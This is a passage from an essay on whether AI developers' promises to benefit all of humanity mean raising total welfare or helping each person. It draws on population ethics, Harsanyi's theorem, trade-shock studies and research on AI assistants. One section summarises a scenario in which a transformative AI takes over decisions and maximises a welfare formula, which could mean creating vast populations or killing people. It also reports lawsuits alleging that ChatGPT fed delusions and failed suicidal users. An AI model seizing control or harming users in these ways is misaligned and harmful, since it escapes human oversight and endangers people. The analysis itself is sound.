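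The commissioners also quoted the aim of distributing benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". They attributed the words to OpenAI's charter, but they come from its tax returns, and four months later OpenAI signed a return without them. The commission wanted the nonprofit to direct money to workers, caregivers and communities at risk of the most harmful effects of AI, which makes most sense if their losses matter even when total welfare is rising. OpenAI's board thanked the commission for its independent findings. According to Newsday, the recommendations don't bind the company.

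Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, found a similar gap in Anthropic's share prospectus. The filing has 69,800 words on risks, including job losses and catastrophes, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that these harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. This is partly a complaint about the type of document, since prospectuses exist to warn investors. His criticism of Anthropic's reporting on public benefit is stronger. Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct materially affects, and he writes that Anthropic's disclosures on this describe "effort rather than results".

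Anthropic's largest pledges also measure effort. Ortutay reports that the company has promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders will give away 80% of their wealth. These figures show how much they will give up, but not whose lives will improve. Cornell professor Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly".

Loose measurement is a problem for both readings, but especially for the aggregate one, because applying it requires knowing the size of every significant gain and loss. None of the developers' texts discussed here contains an estimate of total welfare, or even a unit for it, though a company trying to maximize that total would presumably want to know what it was.

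Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to people other than its investors. He would base it on a register of AI harms that he has compiled with the charity Oxfam. The register has 103 entries so far and records who bore each harm, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label traumatic material. Many of the harms are unrelated to Anthropic's products, and a list of harms can't establish whether AI has done more good than bad. But it could help a developer find people who may be worse off, and the statement that Delaware already requires would be a natural place for Anthropic to report on them.

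## What would it mean to maximize total or average human welfare?

None of the developers has put a number on human welfare, but one can still work out what a developer would do if it had such a number and tried to maximize it. Much depends on whether it maximized the total or the average, and both aims lead to results that fit badly with a promise to benefit "all".

### A fixed population

If the number of people is fixed, total and average welfare rank options the same way, because the average is the total divided by that number. A developer deciding whether to release a product can probably treat the population as fixed, but not over decades, because AI could change the number of people through medicine, prosperity or catastrophe. Anthropic would find this especially hard to ignore because its purpose is humanity's long-term benefit.

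### When the number of people changes

Suppose that a welfare of zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Eight billion people have a welfare of 6 each, and some policy would lead to ten billion people with 5 each:

8 billion × 6 = 48 billion

10 billion × 5 = 50 billion

The total rises by 2 billion units while the average falls from 6 to 5. If the original eight billion people are alive either way, each of them loses one unit. The two billion additional people add 10 billion units, which is more than the 8 billion the original people lose. A developer maximizing the total would therefore choose a policy that makes every existing person worse off, whereas Policy A benefited nine people out of ten.

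Benefiting people means making their lives go better than they otherwise would have, and the newcomers would otherwise have had no lives at all. A defender of the total could say that they have still benefited, since they have good lives, but this requires comparing a life with never existing. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) notes that it is highly controversial whether that comparison makes sense. If it doesn't, the policy raises total welfare without benefiting anybody.

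The same arithmetic works at any level of welfare above zero. A little over five trillion people with a welfare of 0.01 each have a higher total than ten billion people with a welfare of 5 each. The British philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the result that, for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. He compared the larger population to a vast heap of milk bottles that each hold one drop but together hold more milk than a few full ones.

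Some philosophers accept the conclusion, partly because Parfit also found an argument that seems to lead there by harmless steps. The first step takes eight billion people with a welfare of 6 each and adds two billion with a welfare of 1. That hardly seems worse, since the new people have lives worth living and nobody has lost anything. The second step shares the welfare equally, which removes the inequality and gives everyone 5, while the total stays at 50 billion. Anyone who accepts both steps has accepted the larger population, and can repeat them until lives are barely worth living. But the second step isn't harmless if a developer has promised to benefit all of humanity, because it takes one unit of welfare from each of the original eight billion people, to whom the developer made the promise.

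Maximizing the average avoids the repugnant conclusion but has other problems. Under policy A, nine people have 30 and the tenth has 5, for an average of 27.5. If the tenth person died painlessly and nobody missed her, the average would rise to 30. A developer that looked only at the average among the living would count her death as an improvement, even though the average for "all" would have risen only because "all" no longer included her.

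The usual fix is to average over whole lives, including those that have ended. The tenth person then stays in the calculation, and killing her makes her life worse by cutting it short. But preventing a birth would still lead to a higher average whenever the child's life would be good but below average. Parfit also objected, as Nebel repeats, that adding miserable lives can raise the average. If ten people had horrible lives at −50 each, adding ten more at −40 would raise the average from −50 to −45. It is hard to see how ten more people in misery could make things better. The total falls from −500 to −900, which is the more sensible result here.

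### An AI that maximizes welfare

A sufficiently powerful AI might be able to set the size of the human population, which no company can do. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a "transformative" AI, one that does every economically valuable task better than people, after it has taken over the world's main decisions. In most of their scenarios the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing, but they also consider what would happen if its goal were human welfare. They compare three versions of that goal, named after Bentham, Mill and the American philosopher John Rawls.

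| What the AI maximizes | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Total welfare (Bentham) | Create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living |
| Average welfare (Mill) | Keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing |
| The welfare of the worst-off person (Rawls) | Move consumption from rich to poor until everyone has the same |

These are extreme results, and they assume an AI that can redistribute freely and control how many people there are. Growiec and Prettner treat the three goals as special cases of one formula. Leaving out their adjustments for time and for the risk of extinction, the AI maximizes

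*N*^ν × *u*( [*c₁*^μ + *c₂*^μ + … + *c_N*^μ]^(1/μ) )

Here *N* is the number of people, *c₁* to *c_N* are the amounts they consume, and *u* converts consumption into utility, a measure of how much good it does. The exponent ν sets how much the number of people matters, from 1 for Bentham to 0 for Mill and Rawls. The exponent μ sets how much inequality matters. When μ is 1, inequality doesn't matter, and as μ approaches negative infinity, only the smallest share counts.

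None of the three goals guarantees that each person gains. Even the AI that considers only the worst-off person would take from everyone with more than the equal share, so a great many people could be worse off. Growiec and Prettner add that some people would disagree with whatever values of ν and μ the AI used. They conclude that bad outcomes for many people are plausible even if the AI's goals match humanity's in principle.

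They find that an AI maximizing average welfare would consider only the total volume of consumption and ignore who consumes what. This result comes from their formula, which applies *u* to humanity's combined consumption, so a loaf of bread adds the same amount whoever eats it. If they had calculated each person's utility first and then averaged, a loaf would usually do more good for someone hungry, and the AI would have a reason to feed the poor.

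### Why add welfare at all?

Adding is only one way to combine people's welfare into a single figure, and the early utilitarians barely defended it. Bentham told his readers to sum up an act's good and bad tendencies for each person and "take the balance". In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) finds no attempt by Bentham to justify adding.

The economist John Harsanyi supplied a justification in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think it may be the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem concerns prospects, which are options with uncertain results, and a fixed group of people. It has three premises:

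1. The ranking of prospects as better or worse for each person follows expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall follows it too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call the third premise a Pareto principle. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, makes four demands on a ranking:

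- It must compare any two prospects.
- It must be consistent, so that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two others must not change which of them is better.
- No outcome can be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles the matter.

If a ranking meets these demands, one can give each outcome a number, called its utility, and rank prospects by their expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The numbers come from comparing gambles. If a person's worst outcome is set at 0 and her best at 1, then a third outcome that is exactly as good for her as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst has a utility of 0.7.

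From the three premises, Harsanyi proved that one can represent overall value as a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

overall value = *a₁u₁* + *a₂u₂* + … + *aₙuₙ*

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. Under one prospect, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. Under another, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Under both prospects, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The two prospects are therefore equally good for each of them and, by the third premise, equally good overall.

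Write *V*(apple, strawberry) for the overall value of Ann getting an apple and Bob a strawberry. By the second premise, the overall value of a prospect is a probability-weighted average, so

½*V*(apple, strawberry) + ½*V*(coconut, coconut) = ½*V*(apple, coconut) + ½*V*(coconut, strawberry)

Setting the value of two coconuts at zero and doubling both sides gives

*V*(apple, strawberry) = *V*(apple, coconut) + *V*(coconut, strawberry)

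The value of the pair is now split into one part that depends only on Ann's fruit and another that depends only on Bob's. If Bob always gets a coconut, the overall ranking must match Ann's, again by the third premise, so her part is her utility multiplied by some weight. The same argument applies to Bob and extends to any number of people.

The result is surprising because none of the premises involves trading one person's loss for another's gain. The third premise even resembles the each-person reading, since under it a choice is good if it improves everyone's prospects, though not necessarily everyone's actual outcome. Someone who starts from that modest principle and ranks risks consistently ends up adding together different people's welfare.

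But the theorem allows unequal weights, so a developer could count the tenth person's utility at a hundredth of everyone else's and still satisfy all three premises. Ruling that out requires adding a principle of impartiality, on which it makes no difference who has which level of welfare. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the result with equal weights: an outcome in which two people have a utility of 1 each is exactly as good as one in which one person has 2 and the other has 0. And because the theorem assumes a fixed population, it doesn't favour the total over the average or help with the choice between a population of eight billion and one of ten billion.

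Some critics reject the premises. Suppose a single dose of a drug could save either Ann or Bob, and saving either would be equally good. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin for the dose is no better than giving it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought that Harsanyi had taken little account of this concern.

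### Do Harsanyi's numbers measure welfare?

Sen also objected that even if all the premises are true, Harsanyi's utilities need not measure how well off anyone is, because they come from comparing gambles.

Sen makes the point in an imaginary conversation. One speaker has to choose between two outcomes for two people, whose welfare he judges to be 10 and 0 in the first and 5 and 2 in the second. He recommends the second, although its total welfare is 7 rather than 10. He says his choices sometimes obey expected utility theory, and the utilities that then represent them are 10 and 0 for the first outcome and 7 and 4 for the second. The second outcome now has the larger sum, 11 rather than 10. He is maximizing a sum, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, but that sum isn't total welfare, because his utilities already include his dislike of inequality.

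The same can happen with the ten people. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her welfare, one possibility Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss.

| | Neither policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 250 | 275 | 270 |
| Sum of square roots of welfare | 50 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

Someone who adds up the square roots satisfies Harsanyi's premises, treats everyone impartially, and chooses B. In effect, she uses priority weighting, which gives extra weight to the worse off. So the theorem can't show by itself that a developer should choose A.

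Getting from Harsanyi's sum to total welfare requires Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. The hypothesis implies that utility rises in a straight line with welfare. It also implies that for someone with a welfare of 25, a coin toss between 50 and 0 is just as good as staying at 25, though many people would think her better off refusing. John Broome, a philosopher who has done much to popularize Harsanyi's work, concedes that the hypothesis seems implausible at first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together imply that the same attitude to risk is right for everybody, and risk neutrality looks like the least arbitrary one.

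Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, words like "welfare" had no precise quantitative meaning, so nobody could have said whether one gain was exactly twice another. She compares this with calling one box twice the size of another, which could mean twice the height or twice the volume. If she is right, Harsanyi proposed a way of measuring welfare where there had been none, rather than confusing utility with welfare, and Sen's objection is mostly about words. John Weymark, an economist who developed Sen's objection further, accepts in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but he doesn't think it rescues Harsanyi's conclusion.

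Greaves's defence would give the aggregate reading a definite meaning but would do little to reassure the tenth person. If the size of her loss is partly a matter of convention, so is the claim that the gains to the other nine outweigh it. The link that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk draw between risk and inequality holds on either side of the dispute. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and impartiality must be as cautious about inequality between people as about risks within one person's life. A developer that would refuse a gamble between 5 and 30 on behalf of a single user can't be indifferent to leaving one user at 5 and the others at 30.

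### Is there such a thing as total welfare?

Both Harsanyi and his critics compare one person's gains with another's. Ng writes in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that many economists doubt this is possible. Ng disagrees, and proposes using as a unit the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If the doubters are right, total and average welfare are meaningless, and the aggregate reading can't recommend anything.

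Nebel asks the narrower question of whether welfare that can be compared between people can also be added together. He compares welfare with temperature. Two rooms at 2°C don't have a combined temperature of 4°C, because 0°C is the freezing point of water, not the absence of temperature. One can still compare differences in temperature and take an average, but adding requires a scale with a true zero, like those for length and mass.

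For a fixed population this hardly matters. To compare policies A and B, one needs only the gains and losses, and these stay the same wherever zero is. Once the population changes, it matters a great deal. Take the eight billion people at 6 and the ten billion at 5, and suppose that the true zero is 2 units higher than everyone had assumed:

8 billion × 4 = 32 billion

10 billion × 3 = 30 billion

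The smaller population now has the higher total, although nobody's life has changed. The averages, 4 and 3, stay in the same order. So a developer that wanted to maximize total welfare over the long term would have to know exactly how good a life must be to add to the total, and an error of one unit would make its preferred policy tie with the alternative.

Nebel looks for a true zero by asking what it could mean to add lives together. We can add lengths because we can lay two rods end to end and measure the result. The nearest equivalent for welfare might be to imagine one person living every life in turn, and to ask how good that sequence would be for her. But then repeating a good life would always make the sequence better, and someone might reasonably enjoy her life without wanting to repeat it. One could instead imagine the lives side by side and ask how good that population is. That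 works only if a population's goodness is the sum of the goodness of its lives, which is what the defender of total welfare was trying to show.

Nebel concludes only that philosophers can't take total welfare for granted, not that it doesn't exist. Using the average instead doesn't easily avoid the difficulty. He points out that if welfare has no true zero, then on modest assumptions we have to judge each additional life by whether it is above or below the average, and this brings back the problem of Parfit's miserable people at −40.

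### Money and welfare

Money has a true zero and a common unit, which makes it a tempting substitute. Altman and Pachocki used average income in this way when they described what electricity had done for America. But a given sum usually matters more to someone who has little. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which a person's welfare rises with the natural logarithm of her income:

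welfare = ln(income)

On this formula, equal percentage changes have equal effects. Doubling someone's income adds about 0.693 whether she is a cleaner or a banker.

Suppose an AI system raises one person's income from 1,000,000 to 1,100,000 and cuts another's from 10,000 to 5,000.

| | Change in income | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Richer person | +100,000 | ln(1,100,000 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ +0.095 |
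| Poorer person | −5,000 | ln(5,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ −0.693 |
| Total | +95,000 | ≈ −0.598 |

Total income has risen by 95,000 and average income by 47,500, but total and average welfare have both fallen. The richer person would have to gain 1,000,000 to offset the poorer person's loss of 5,000. A developer could therefore report a large contribution to economic growth and still fail on the aggregate reading.

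How far the result tilts towards the poor depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Growiec and Prettner use a family of formulas with a number θ that controls this:

*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

At θ = 0 an extra unit of money is worth the same to everybody, and as θ approaches 1 the formula becomes the logarithm. They try values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, in line with most estimates of individuals' attitudes to risk. Applied to the same two people, the formula gives these results:

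| θ | Poorer person's loss as a multiple of the richer person's gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 7.3 |
| 1.5 | 89 |
| 2 | 1,100 |

The loss is larger than the gain at every value of θ they consider realistic, but how many times larger is much less certain. Treating θ as a fact about welfare also requires something like Bernoulli's hypothesis, because the estimates of θ come from how people deal with risk.

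When θ is above 1, utility also has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth adds little to lives that are already comfortable. Growiec and Prettner use this to argue that a planner maximizing humanity's welfare would give up a lot of growth to avoid a small risk of extinction, and might choose not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk couldn't be brought to zero.

Diminishing returns therefore give a welfare maximizer a reason to favor the poor, as one of O'Keefe's readers pointed out, and that reason can be strong. With logarithmic utility, moving 1,000 from the person with 1,000,000 to the person with 10,000 lowers the first person's utility by about 0.001 and raises the second's by about 0.095. If transfers were free and everyone got the same welfare from the same income, the maximizer would keep moving money until incomes were equal.

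Transfers are rarely free, however. If half the money is lost to administration or reduced effort, a maximizer using the logarithm stops transferring money once the richer person has twice as much as the poorer one. If nine-tenths is lost, it stops when the richer person still has ten times as much.

People also differ in how much they benefit from money. Suppose an illness halves the welfare a man gets from any percentage increase in his income. A maximizer dividing a fixed sum between him and a healthy woman would give him a third and her two-thirds, even though he is ill. Sen based a well-known objection to utilitarianism on cases like this.

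The push applies to money, not to welfare. The figures for policy A are already in units of welfare, so they include any diminishing returns, and A still has the higher total. Even with money, enough gains to richer people can outweigh a poor person's loss. On the logarithmic formula, the welfare lost by halving one poor person's income is greater than the welfare gained by giving 100,000 to each of seven millionaires, but less than that gained by giving it to each of eight.

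## How can a large net gain leave identifiable people worse off?

Most people buy thousands of things and sell only one, their labour. When something becomes cheaper, everyone who buys it gains a little, while the people who used to make it can lose most of their income.

Suppose AI lowers the price of translation. A million customers each save $50 a year, which most would barely notice, while a thousand translators each lose $30,000 of the $50,000 they used to earn. The customers gain $50 million and the translators lose $30 million, for a net gain of $20 million. Total welfare can rise too. If every customer also earns $50,000, the logarithmic formula gives the customers a combined gain of about 1,000 units and the translators a combined loss of about 916.

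The translators are a small group with large losses, while the gains are small and spread across a great many people. IZA World of Labor's *Trade and labor markets* similarly describes international trade as a source of "diffuse benefits and concentrated costs".

People can depend on an old arrangement even if their skills aren't tied to it. When a factory closes, a local shopkeeper who never worked in manufacturing can lose her customers and much of the value of her house. Other people depend on an arrangement for their safety, such as a teenager in distress who would once have reached a trained counsellor and now reaches a chatbot.

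Losses would spread out if people could easily change jobs and move house, and until recently most economists expected this to happen. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) illustrates that view with furniture factories closing in North Hickory, North Carolina. If the workers could move freely, they would compete for jobs with similar workers all over the country, which would lower wages a little in Houston and Miami and leave nobody in Hickory much worse off than anyone else. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared this prediction with what happened when Chinese goods arrived.

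### Chinese imports and American jobs

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015, as the country opened its economy and joined the World Trade Organization. The surge levelled off around 2010, so economists can follow its effects for most of a decade afterwards.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. They measured each zone's exposure by how fast Chinese imports grew in the industries that employed people there at the start, so a zone full of furniture factories was more exposed than one full of hospitals. Imports can also grow because Americans want more of a product, so the economists used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from changes in China.

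By 2019, competition from China had eliminated about 1.5 manufacturing jobs for every 100 working-age adults in an area with average exposure, or 55% of the total decline in manufacturing employment over the period. Other employers did not make up the difference, so overall employment fell by 86% of the manufacturing loss. Few people moved away, and among those born in the United States, only 25-to-39-year-olds left in noticeable numbers. Government payments replaced little of the lost income, and according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021), the federal programme for workers displaced by trade had a "vanishingly small" effect on income per person in these areas.

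These figures compare more exposed zones with less exposed ones, so they can't establish on their own that any zone was worse off than it would have been without the imports. If trade with China made every zone 2% richer but cost the exposed ones 1%, the exposed zones would appear to have lost despite a net gain. Determining whether they actually lost also requires an estimate of what the whole country gained.

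Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2018), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, estimated this with a model of the world economy that divides the United States into 50 states and 22 industries. Households in the model choose where to work, and changing industry or state is costly. The economists ran it with the rise in Chinese productivity between 2000 and 2007 and again without it. The rise increased US welfare by 0.2%, which is worth roughly $100 a year to a household that spends $50,000. It also eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs, or 16% of those that disappeared over the period. (Equitable Growth (2025) attributes about a quarter of the decline to China and puts the loss at 1.5 million to 2 million jobs, although a quarter of the 3.4 million that disappeared would be 850,000.)

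The average effect was 0.2%, but the effect on particular industries in particular states ranged from a loss of about 0.8% to a gain of 1%. In the long run every state gained, but real wages in manufacturing fell while the shock lasted, because workers couldn't move immediately.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson think the losses were larger than such models predict. They subtracted each zone's estimated loss of income from several estimates of the national gain and counted the zones that came out behind:

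| Assumed national gain | Commuting zones with a net loss | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22%, the upper end of two trade models | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44%, double that figure | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25%, from a study of consumer prices | 82 | 6.3% |

Even on the most generous assumption, about 18 million people lived in places where average real income fell. The exact shares are uncertain. The estimated effect on incomes up to 2019 is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, although it is significant for every end date from 2014 to 2018. The calculation also assumes that cheaper goods helped every zone equally. This seems reasonable because other research finds that imports make up a similar share of spending for rich and poor households.

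A zone's average also hides differences among its residents. In the harder-hit zones, low-paid workers lost a larger percentage of their earnings than well-paid ones, so some people probably lost out in zones that gained overall, and some gained in zones that lost.

A planner who followed the aggregate reading, and so wanted only the highest total, would still have let the imports in. Hanson told Brookings that nothing in the paper challenges the idea that free trade raises national output.

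### A place can recover without its workers

The latest research by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, *Places versus people* (2025), follows individual workers as well as places. It links US Census Bureau records of people's jobs and earnings from 2000 to 2019 to show who lost work and who filled the new jobs.

The exposed places recovered after 2010, and by 2019 they had gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost within it, compared with less exposed places. But the new jobs went mostly to other people, especially young adults starting work and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Many were in lower-paying services such as shops, restaurants and schools.

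People who worked in manufacturing in 2000 fared worse. The table compares them with manufacturing workers in places less exposed by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread.

| Situation in 2019 | Difference in share of workers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Still in manufacturing in the same area | −1.19 |
| Working in another area | −1.63 |
| Working outside manufacturing in the same area | +2.49 |
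| All employment | −0.33 |

The gap in overall employment was close to a full percentage point in 2010, and most of it had closed by 2019. But many workers had moved into lower-paying industries. Workers in the top third of earnings in 2000 had almost caught up, while those in the bottom third lost the most, partly because fewer of them went on to well-paid jobs.

Economists had expected people to leave places that were losing jobs, but these workers became less likely to move to other areas.

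By 2019 a town could have more jobs than before while a former machinist there stocked shelves for less than he used to earn. Someone who took "all of humanity" to mean every region would call this a recovery, because the gain to a young woman who took a new job at the hospital would offset his loss.

### AI and the first job

The evidence on AI and jobs covers a much shorter period, and the cause of the changes is less clear. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, which together employed between 3.5 million and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

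Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%, so there is no sign of AI destroying jobs across the economy.

Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed groups had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, but they had 89:

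1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. The decline is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where AI mainly helps people do their own work.

The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, not an estimate of how many young people AI has put out of work. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer has a job, but she widens the gap by lowering employment in exposed occupations and raising it in the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown AI to be the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation requires, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. But it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they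 exclude technology firms.

Other researchers have found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In a 2025 working paper, they reported no significant effect of chatbots on either and ruled out average changes larger than 1%. In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, used a national household survey to measure how quickly Americans were changing occupations and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations had changed only about one percentage point more than it had over a similar period when the internet was spreading.

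These results conflict less than they seem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find little effect on workers as a whole, and 22-to-25-year-olds are too small a group to move a national average much. The Danish survey covered people who already had jobs, while the American gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners. The Danish data also end in 2024, and AI systems have improved a lot since then.

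If AI hurts workers mainly by slowing hiring, the people it harms will be harder to identify than those harmed by Chinese imports. A furniture worker knows when his factory closed and may know why. A 23-year-old who gets no reply to her job applications can't tell whether the cause is AI, high interest rates or a better candidate, and the firm that never advertised the job can't tell either.

### Losses other than income

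Lost income can lead to other kinds of loss. In the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, Autor, Dorn and Hanson note larger increases in single parenthood, child poverty and deaths related to drugs and alcohol.

AI may also harm people directly, without affecting their work. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, particularly for children. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to dissuade people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on rules for all developers.

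If the allegations about suicide are true, some users have lost any chance of benefiting from AI later in life, while a translator still has that chance. A great many small conveniences to other users could still make total welfare higher, but whether they could outweigh a death is a separate moral question.

### One assistant, two kinds of user

Some users of a product can also lose simply because other users want something different. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models an AI assistant that shortens a list of options before the user picks one. Maps, search engines and film recommendations often work this way. Users sometimes misjudge which option is best for them, so a shorter list can help by removing options they might choose by mistake. But users also want different things, and the assistant doesn't know which type of user it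 is helping.

The assistant's designer could pursue either of two goals. Let *pᵢ* be the share of users of type *i*, *Uᵢ* their expected utility with the assistant, and *Hᵢ* their expected utility when they choose alone.

- Utilitarian welfare is the average over all users, *p₁U₁* + *p₂U₂* + … + *pₙUₙ*, and the designer makes it as high as possible.
- Uplift requires that *Uᵢ* is greater than *Hᵢ* for every type of user.

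These are close to the aggregate and each-person readings, applied to one product. Uplift is somewhat weaker than the each-person reading because it concerns what types of user can expect, so an individual could still be unlucky.

Take three driving routes, of which the assistant shows two. For 99% of drivers only route 1 is any good, and for the other 1% only route 2 is. Choosing alone, each driver picks the right route 80% of the time, confuses it with the other group's favourite 15% of the time, and picks route 3 the remaining 5%. When the assistant hides a route, the driver chooses between the other two in the same proportions as before. (The numbers are illustrative, but the set-up follows the model.)

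| Chance of picking the right route | No assistant | Shows routes 1 and 3 | Shows routes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 99% who need route 1 | 80% | 94% | 84% |
| The 1% who need route 2 | 80% | 0% | 84% |
| Average | 80% | 93% | 84% |

Showing routes 1 and 3 gives the highest average benefit because it leaves out route 2, which the majority is most likely to choose by mistake. But route 2 is the only route the minority wants. Showing routes 1 and 2 helps everybody, but by less on average. This is the same choice as between policy A and policy B, and the designer faces it without any ill will towards the minority.

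Song and colleagues prove that an assistant with no randomness can always achieve the highest possible welfare. Uplift sometimes needs randomness, because an assistant that occasionally shows an unusual option helps the few people who want it a lot and harms everyone else only slightly. If the assistant in the example showed routes 1 and 2 one time in ten, the minority's chance would rise from zero to about 8%, while the majority's would fall by only one percentage point. That is still far from enough for uplift, since the minority would do much better alone.

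Uplift is sometimes impossible, for instance when users' favourites are too varied to fit on a short list. Song and colleagues prove that finding out whether it is possible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Finding the assistant with the highest welfare is also NP-hard, so neither goal is easy to compute.

Where uplift is possible, requiring it may reduce welfare only slightly. In a simulation with six options, the largest reduction was from 0.989 to 0.954, or about 3.5%. Song and colleagues also used real sushi rankings from about 5,000 people to design a menu of three of five items. At most levels of user accuracy they tried, the menu with the highest welfare left far fewer people better off than a menu that followed the most common ranking. The rankings don't show how strongly people preferred one sushi to another, so the researchers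 had to assign those values themselves.

The model doesn't include the option of turning the assistant off. A driver who notices that the map keeps leaving out her best route can ignore it, which limits what she loses. But she may not notice, since she never sees what the assistant removed. An employee whose firm requires the software may have no choice. A translator can't opt out either, because she loses work when other people use AI.

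### When training misses the average

The designer in that model knows what every type of user wants, but chatbot developers have to infer it, often by showing people two answers and asking which they prefer. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a single scoring model to everyone's choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

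In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether training with a single scoring model at least gives users high average utility. They call this model a "mythical" user because it represents people who disagree as if they were one person. They measure failure by distortion, which is the highest average utility that training could have achieved divided by the average it did achieve. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users get, on average, half the utility they could have had.

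They assume that people choose somewhat randomly but more reliably when the difference matters more to them. The chance that someone prefers answer *x* to answer *y* is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))))

where *u* is her utility for each answer, between 0 and 1, and β sets how reliably she chooses.

The trouble is that choices reflect strong feelings only weakly. Let β be 5, and suppose that one user in five gets a utility of 1 from a detailed answer and 0 from a brief one. The other four get 0.1 from the brief answer and 0 from the detailed one. The minority picks the detailed answer about 99% of the time, and the majority picks it about 38% of the time:

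0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50

The comparisons come out as a tie, even though the detailed answer has an average utility of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, two and a half times the brief answer's 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If there are many different brief answers and each user makes only one comparison, every answer wins half the time, so no training method can pick out the detailed one.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. When each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, which is 2.5 here. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves that guarantee by finding answers that hold up well against any alternative. RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher, at least about β when β is large. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that constraint RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β. These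 results are mathematical worst cases and don't measure how much ChatGPT or Claude disappoints its users.

The minority loses here because training fails to maximize the average, whereas in the routes example maximizing the average meant sacrificing the minority. A developer that could measure utility directly would choose the detailed answer for the sake of the one user in five who cares about it. That answer would still fail the each-person test if the other four would otherwise have received a brief one. But a developer that accepts the aggregate reading can't assume that training models on people's stated preferences serves total welfare.

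### From groups to named people

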